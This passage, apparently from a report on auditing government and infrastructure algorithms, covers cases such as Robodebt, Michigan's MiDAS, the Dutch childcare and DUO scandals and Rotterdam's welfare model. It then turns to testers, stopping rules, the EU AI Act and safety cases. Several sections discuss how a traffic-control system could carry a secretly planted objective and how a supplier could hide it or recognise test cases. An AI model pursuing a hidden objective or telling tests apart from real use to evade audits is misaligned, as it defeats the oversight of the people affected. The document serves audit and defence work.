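The evidence about intent changed as more records became available. In 2021 the judge saw little to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, and the claimants added an allegation that named officials knew it was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent. The government settled, agreeing to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of an earlier A$112 million, so no trial has tested what each official knew.

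Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no human involvement. According to court records, it spread earnings over weeks in which people may not have worked and treated a missing reply to a questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. When the agency reviewed 22,427 fully automatic findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. At that rate, a staff member who decided 20 of the cases again by hand in the first month would have found 18 or 19 errors on average. Running the system on old cases that staff had already decided would probably have exposed the fault before launch. The automatic findings ended about four months after claimants sued in federal court.

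The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to blame on missing tests. The tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors in their paperwork or payments. A machine-learning model selected some of the parents for investigation, and critics, including the data protection authority, objected that one of its inputs was whether a person was a Dutch national. Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played. Changing the nationality input would have shown how it affected the scores, but no test of the model could have exposed the repayment rule, which was a matter of policy and law. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, and an internal legal adviser recommended compensation the same year. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020.

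| Failure | How long the harm lasted | Early warning | Would a test before launch have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years and 4 months | Legal advice, months before launch | Yes, using real payslips |
| Michigan | 1 year and 10 months | Errors in almost any sample of findings | Probably, using old cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least 6 years | Families' complaints, upheld by the Ombudsman in 2017 | The use of nationality, but not the repayment rule |

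Testing would have mattered most in Michigan. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials had the warnings and carried on.

### Complaints and appeals as data

The manager of the Australian department's appeals branch said that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions each a year, though the staff had other work. Reading a random sample would have been enough. If only 5% of the decisions had concerned averaging, a random sample of 100 would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one, and one ruling that the debts lacked a legal basis was reason to ask a lawyer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the 2021 judgment, according to which the hardship could have been avoided if the government had heeded the tribunal or appealed.

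An operator should record what each appeal was about, who brought it, how it ended and which version of the system made the decision. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are sound. The Federal Court, for example, described many of Robodebt's targets as ill-equipped to understand or challenge a debt. A low success rate can also mislead. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, so the success rate before then would have made a harsh policy look sound.

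### What staff added to a formula's bias

Monitoring only the model can miss most of a harm. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students for the risk that they were falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The formula used only course type, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then went down the ranked list and chose whom to investigate.

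Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows students through each stage, using national statistics on about 248,650 grant holders in 2014. It compares students of Dutch origin with students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was.

| Stage | Non-European background, compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The formula rated them high risk | 2.0 times as often |
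| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |
| DUO upheld their objection | Equally often |

If staff had picked at random from the high-risk list, the second ratio would have stayed at 2.0, but their selection roughly tripled it. Among students the formula had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that the working instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he regretted the effect.

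In this case, human review made the disparity much worse, although it is often proposed as a safeguard against a biased model. The objections procedure treated everyone alike, but it did not undo the disparity from the earlier stages, and students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who objected.

The fall from 6.2 to 3.0 also needs an explanation. If both figures cover the same students, visits to non-European students found no misuse only about half as often as visits to the other group. Perhaps misuse was more common among non-European students, or inspectors judged what they saw differently. Algorithm Audit could not tell which, because DUO's random sample was too small. A large enough sample would have been practical. If 4% of one group and 8% of the other misused the grant, 550 random checks in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DUO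 selected and checked roughly 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to data protection authority figures reported by DataGuidance, and those 1,100 checks are about a twentieth of that number.

DUO had never evaluated how the formula worked, according to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* (2024). The warning came from journalists, who asked lawyers about their clients and learned that 367 of 376 (97.6%) had a migration background. Lawyers' clients are not a random sample, but the share was plainly high enough to follow up. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

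DUO did not hold data on students' origins, a common difficulty for public bodies. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried a method that works without such data. Their software repeatedly splits students into groups to isolate those the formula treats differently, then checks the differences on a fifth of the data it has not yet used. It found three groups, in which the formula had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students high risk. National statistics suggested that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these groups had a non-European background. Since the formula had only three inputs, the groups partly restate its rules, and estimating the students' origins still required outside statistics. The method is useful for deciding where to look, and Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts.

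### When nobody can separate the software from the staff

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, proposes candidates to employers. An employee turns each vacancy into search terms, a third-party platform called TalentClue returns profiles, and the employee draws up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

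Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. This 1.7-point gap was not statistically significant. It would be significant only with more than about 3,300 hires. An audit that checked only this overall gap would have passed the system and missed differences in shortlisting. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached the shortlist, while the rates for part-time jobs were almost equal. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the rates were 7.4% for women and 9.5% for men. The hiring figure was also the least reliable, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

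The results also drifted. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although no one had documented any retraining or correction. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would alone have cut the gap to about 3.25 points, so the improvement is real but smaller than it looks. An audit in only one of those years would have misrepresented the other.

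Five years of data could not show whether the platform or the staff caused the disparities. The supplier kept its ranking method secret, even from the agency. Staff could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did, which words they searched for, or whom the platform left out. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data, though that might be a fault in the records. The data also lacked qualifications, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. Logging the search terms and the excluded profiles would take little effort and would let the next auditor separate the platform's effect from the staff's.

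In Rotterdam, the surrounding process shaped the model itself. Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, and its training data included people investigated after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. When Lighthouse Reports tested the model by swapping people's characteristics in the data, people were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Age was the most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880.

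The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, the model's rate was about 31%, against 21% for random selection, so roughly two in three investigations would still have found nothing. The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so they could show that the model scored groups differently but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

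### A fresh audit after each update

Rotterdam retrained its model every year. Only 70% of the inputs were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions, so auditors of the earlier version would have learned fairly little about the later one. The city's code contained a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

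An easy first step after an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and study those where they disagree. Suppose a retrained fraud model still flags 5% of 100,000 claims, but 1,500 of them are newly flagged and 1,500 others no longer are. The auditor can check who filed the newly flagged claims. For the invented city's controller, the testers should also repeat the toll-road tests, since an update is a convenient time to insert a bonus. These checks fail if a supplier changes the software without notice, so the contract should require a version number and a warning.

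### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule specifies a measurement, a limit, the person who must act, the deadline and what will replace the system. For example, the city's rule might require the head of traffic to restore the old timings at the eastern crossings within a day if the CUSUM there passes 25. The head of traffic would not need the supplier's consent, and the controller could return only after an independent test. Stopping the system also has drawbacks, so this rule covers only the eastern crossings.

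Such a rule should be agreed before anyone depends on the system. The Australian government had counted on A$1.7 billion in savings from Robodebt, so ending the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere. According to the Federal Court of Australia in 2026, the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, yet the scheme continued for another two and a half years. Rotterdam changed its model's inputs four times before giving up on removing the bias. A rule that allowed two attempts might have ended the harm sooner. Amsterdam, by contrast, dropped Smart Check within months of a bad pilot.

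A stopping rule is useful only if there is a working fallback. Old signal timings stop fitting the traffic, and engineers who once processed outage requests by hand forget how or leave, so the fallback needs regular use. If the city restores its old timings in one random week in ten, it keeps the fallback in working order and also gets its comparison group.

A fallback can be simpler than the system it replaces. When the Dutch minister suspended DUO's formula, he ordered checks only on a random sample of students, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. Random checks find less misuse per visit, but they required no new software and could supply the unbiased data that DUO had lacked for a decade.

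## Who tests, with what access, and what do the rules require?

Rotterdam never checked its welfare model for bias itself, and journalists could test the model only because the city had released the code by mistake. Even an inexpensive, well-designed test may never happen if nobody has both access to the system and a reason to test it.

### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | What it can usually see | Who pays | What it has reason to overlook |
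|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Code, training data and its own test results, but little of how each customer uses the system | The supplier | Faults that would cost it a sale |
| Operator | Live decisions, complaints and local records, but often not the code | Taxpayers or customers | Failures of a system it chose and budgeted for |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the operator or the supplier | Findings that would cost it the next contract |
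| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry | Harms outside its legal remit |
| Outsiders, such as journalists and academics | Outputs, public records and sometimes leaks | Newsrooms, universities and donors | Dull systems, and systems that turn out to work |

The supplier of the invented traffic controller could find a toll bonus fastest, by reading its own code, but it is also the most likely to have put the bonus there. The city can measure how long pedestrians wait at the kerb whenever it likes, but a transport department that recommended the purchase will be reluctant to publish bad results.

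Outsiders have the least to lose, but they usually also have the least access. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes Amnesty International's attempt to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links government records about the same person. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human-rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, campaigners went to court over the city's facial-recognition system, which could legally search only for fugitives. A court-ordered technical examination showed that the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

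### Who pays the auditor, and who publishes

Eticas, Galdon Clavell's AI auditing organisation, audited a national model in a Latin American country in 2019 and 2020. The model predicted which children were at risk, scoring 3.9 million of them using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Eticas found that in practice the model detected poverty, and that it often scored children from populations missing from its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report has never been released.

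Even the 2026 account withholds the country's name, so parents there cannot learn that the model may have scored their children, and nobody can check the findings. Eticas also has a commercial interest in more audits, which is a reason to treat its case for them with some caution. Still, this audit apparently found a serious fault, and the public got nothing from it. Eticas and the Inter-American Development Bank, which had paid for the work, did publish an audit of Robot Laura, a program that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms.

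Who pays auditors can affect what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show which mattered most. It is also easier to recheck a pollution reading than a finding about a language model's objective.

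The invented city could copy much of this cheaply. The council's audit committee, not the transport department, would choose the auditor and pay a fee that does not depend on the findings. The audit contract would set a date for publishing the report. The purchase contract should also guarantee the auditor access to the code, training records and logs, because the city loses most of its bargaining power once it signs. If the supplier worries about trade secrets, the auditor can read the code on the supplier's premises and keep it confidential, but the city should not agree to keep the findings secret.

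### Passing the standard and missing the point

Even a published report can contain very little information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to fill in a FactSheet with 23 questions about each AI product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. In 21, the supplier gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Other suppliers gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal tests, without describing the test data. In 22, the supplier disclosed little or nothing about the training data.

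The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable register, so competitors as well as customers can see any weakness a supplier admits. Some of the suppliers whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed openly treated the form as advertising. But officials and suppliers also found it useful for starting a conversation. A buyer who reads "90% accuracy" can at least ask whose cases the supplier tested, how many there were, and whose cases made up the 10% the system got wrong.

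A formal audit standard can fail in a similar way. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. A standard called ASB 018 sets out how laboratories should test the software before using it in real cases. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) read five public test reports on the same product from four laboratories. They resolved every ambiguity in the laboratories' favour and concluded that all five reports could count as compliant.

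The standard is meant to establish which samples the software can handle, based on the failures that testing exposes. None of the five reports set such limits. The limits matter in court because American federal judges have excluded DNA results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested.

The software also needs an analyst to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample. Two of the audits used the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In one audit that used analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. An audit that uses the true number therefore leaves out one of the most likely sources of error. Jin and colleagues also found signs, such as the developer's copyright notice, that the developer had done some of the testing itself.

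Five reports are a small sample of what are probably about a hundred, and three of the five predate the standard. But the standard's wording is weak, because a laboratory required to "address" or "consider" something can do so without testing anything. Similarly, if a city requires its supplier to "consider effects on pedestrians", the supplier can comply by writing a paragraph about them. The city would do better to require eight weeks of measured waits at every crossing, and to forbid the controller wherever the average wait rises by more than four seconds.

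Public registers can leave out how staff use a system. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of them were for internal use. The entries describe technical capabilities and efficiency but include little about staff discretion, training or how staff deal with uncertain results. A register entry listing the three inputs to DUO's student-grant formula, for example, would not have shown that staff were adding to its bias. Das and colleagues studied only the entries, so their findings are not evidence that the systems work badly. Outsiders can still use a register to learn which systems exist, and so what to ask about.

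### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. Most of the Act's testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The Act's exemption for preparatory work does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the city probably could not claim it by arguing that Smart Check only picked cases for a person to examine.

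For infrastructure, the Act covers AI only if it is a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2026 amendments, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component, but a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still is.

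The invented controller may or may not count as high-risk under this test. If a software fault could give two conflicting streams of traffic a green light together, the controller is high-risk. If separate hardware makes that impossible, the supplier can argue that a failure would cause only queues. Either way, the legal test is a poor fit for side effects and hidden objectives, because neither has to involve a malfunction. A controller that makes pedestrians wait an extra 20 seconds, or fills a toll road with traffic, may be working as its makers built it.

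### What must a supplier show?

The supplier of a high-risk system for benefits or infrastructure must itself assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessment body.

The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics chosen beforehand. This duty covers side effects only if they threaten one of those three things. Longer waits for pedestrians at a crossing, for example, hardly count until people start crossing on red, which is a safety risk.

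The Act contains no general duty to search for hidden objectives, but it does require suppliers to guard against attackers who tamper with training data or models. The supplier's technical file must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for, so a supplier with a secret toll bonus would have to disclose it there. If the supplier left it out, a regulator who later found the bonus in the code could use the omission as evidence. An objective that training produced by accident would not appear in the file, because nobody designed it.

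### The exemption for infrastructure

Public bodies must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use most high-risk systems. They must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups face and how they will respond if those harms occur. The rule, which the European Commission publishes online as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, exempts the infrastructure category. The 2026 amendments left this exemption in place and changed only how the assessment can reuse data-protection paperwork and which template it follows.

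A benefits office must therefore ask who its model could hurt, but a council buying a traffic controller need not, even if the controller is high-risk. The supplier's risk analysis is a weak substitute, because a company that sells to 50 cities won't know that a particular crossing lies between a care home and a clinic. Data-protection law requires an assessment only when a system uses personal data, and a controller that only counts cars may not use any.

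The infrastructure category has two further exceptions. People affected by a decision have no right under the Act to an explanation of the system's part in it, and suppliers register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database. There are security reasons for not publishing how a power grid works, but they do not explain why a council should not have to publicly list an AI system that manages its road traffic.

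### Trials, monitoring and access

A supplier can test a high-risk system on real people before completing the conformity assessment, if the regulator approves a plan. The trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. These protections are sensible for a benefits trial, but it is hard to see how a city could get informed consent from everyone who crosses a road. The time limit is too short to detect effects like those in the Swiss refugee trial, which took more than a year to appear. Once the supplier has completed the assessment, a city can run a similar pilot as ordinary use, without these conditions.

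After launch, the supplier must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Operators must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is much too short for a harm like DUO's, which lasted a decade.

A provision that the European Union added in 2026 lets operators process sensitive data, such as the ethnic-origin data that DUO lacked, to detect and correct bias. They can do so only if no other data would suffice and they meet strict safeguards. The provision explicitly does not require them to look for bias.

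Under the EU AI Act, national regulators can demand a supplier's documents and training data. They can also demand its source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other methods have proved insufficient. Equality bodies can get documents through these regulators and can ask them to organise a technical test. When a company builds a product on its own language model, the regulator is often the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead. The AI Office can enter premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. The Act gives journalists, academics and privately hired auditors no right of access.

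| High-risk system | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for benefits or infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Any other older system | Only after a significant design change |

The last row could matter a great deal for privately owned utilities. If a supplier sells a grid controller before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards, and a private utility can run the controller indefinitely without the main duties applying.

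### American rules and voluntary guidance

The main US federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies but not cities, states or private utilities. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet its minimum requirements or stop using such systems. The requirements include testing before launch, an impact assessment with an independent review inside the agency, continued monitoring for harm, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

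The impact assessment and monitoring both cover harm to the public, so in effect they serve as a search for side effects. The memorandum has no equivalent requirement for hidden objectives. If an agency cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the system and observe the answers, or send test data to the supplier and get the results back. The second method is weaker, because a supplier with something to hide will know which cases are the test.

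In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The guidance "encourages" operators to follow four principles but does not bind them. The agencies ask operators to watch for side effects, including false alarms that distract staff and the loss of manual skills. They also warn that attackers can manipulate data, models and software. But they define safety as physical safety, so a controller could meet their definition while making one district wait far longer than another.

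The critical-infrastructure profile that NIST, the US standards institute, is developing will also be voluntary. In April 2026, NIST was still inviting people, on the page for its *Concept Note*, to join the group that would comment on drafts. Sheh and Stanley list rigorous testing and more visibility into AI supply chains among the profile's aims. Supply-chain visibility could help expose a planted objective, but these aims don't require anyone to look for one.

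The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, runs a more detailed project for electricity companies called SAFERai.power. Its website, EPRI's *SAFERai*, describes a "risk file" for each important use of AI, with separate evidence from the supplier about the product and from the utility about its own set-up. This is a good division because a sound product can become dangerous when a utility gives it the wrong permissions. Founding members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year and can include AI suppliers as well as utilities, so companies that the method will assess may help to write it. EPRI plans to release the full toolkit in 2028.

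| Instrument | Does it bind? | Search for side effects | Search for hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Required for health, safety and fundamental rights | Not required, apart from protection against tampering |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for US federal agencies | Required | Not required |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | No | Recommended, mainly for physical safety | Recommended only for tampering |
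| NIST profile | No, and still in development | No requirement | No requirement |
| SAFERai.power | No, and still in development | Planned as part of the risk file | Not among the announced components |

A city that wants a test for secret loyalties will therefore have to write one into its contract.

### Joining the tests together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators began to require one for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For the invented city, the main claim might be that the harm the controller causes stays within the limits the council approved.

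| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Average waits in the east rise by no more than four seconds | A trial by district, with waits timed at the kerb | Drivers had not finished changing their routes |
| People who walk slowly do not lose far more than others | A trial that deliberately recruits enough of them | The worst affected had stopped going out |
| The controller does not favour the toll road | Code review, and tests that swap the roads | The lights run different code |
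| The approved version is the one in use | A digital fingerprint of the installed files | The supplier can update it remotely |
| The city will stop a new harm quickly | Monitoring charts and a stopping rule | Nobody acts on the alarm |

Laying the argument out this way shows which claims have no test and which expensive tests support no claim. It also shows how doubts add up. If the city is 90% sure of each of the five claims and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be from 50% to 90%.

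The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as paperwork and left many of the hazards unresolved. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who co-wrote the handbook on hazard analysis, has argued that engineers should instead look for the ways a system could be unsafe.

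A city can do both. The supplier writes the safety case, and the council's audit committee pays a separate team to write the case against it. That team has the same access to the code as the supplier and is paid extra for every serious gap it finds. For the toll road, the team would assume that the bonus exists and work out how the supplier would have hidden it.
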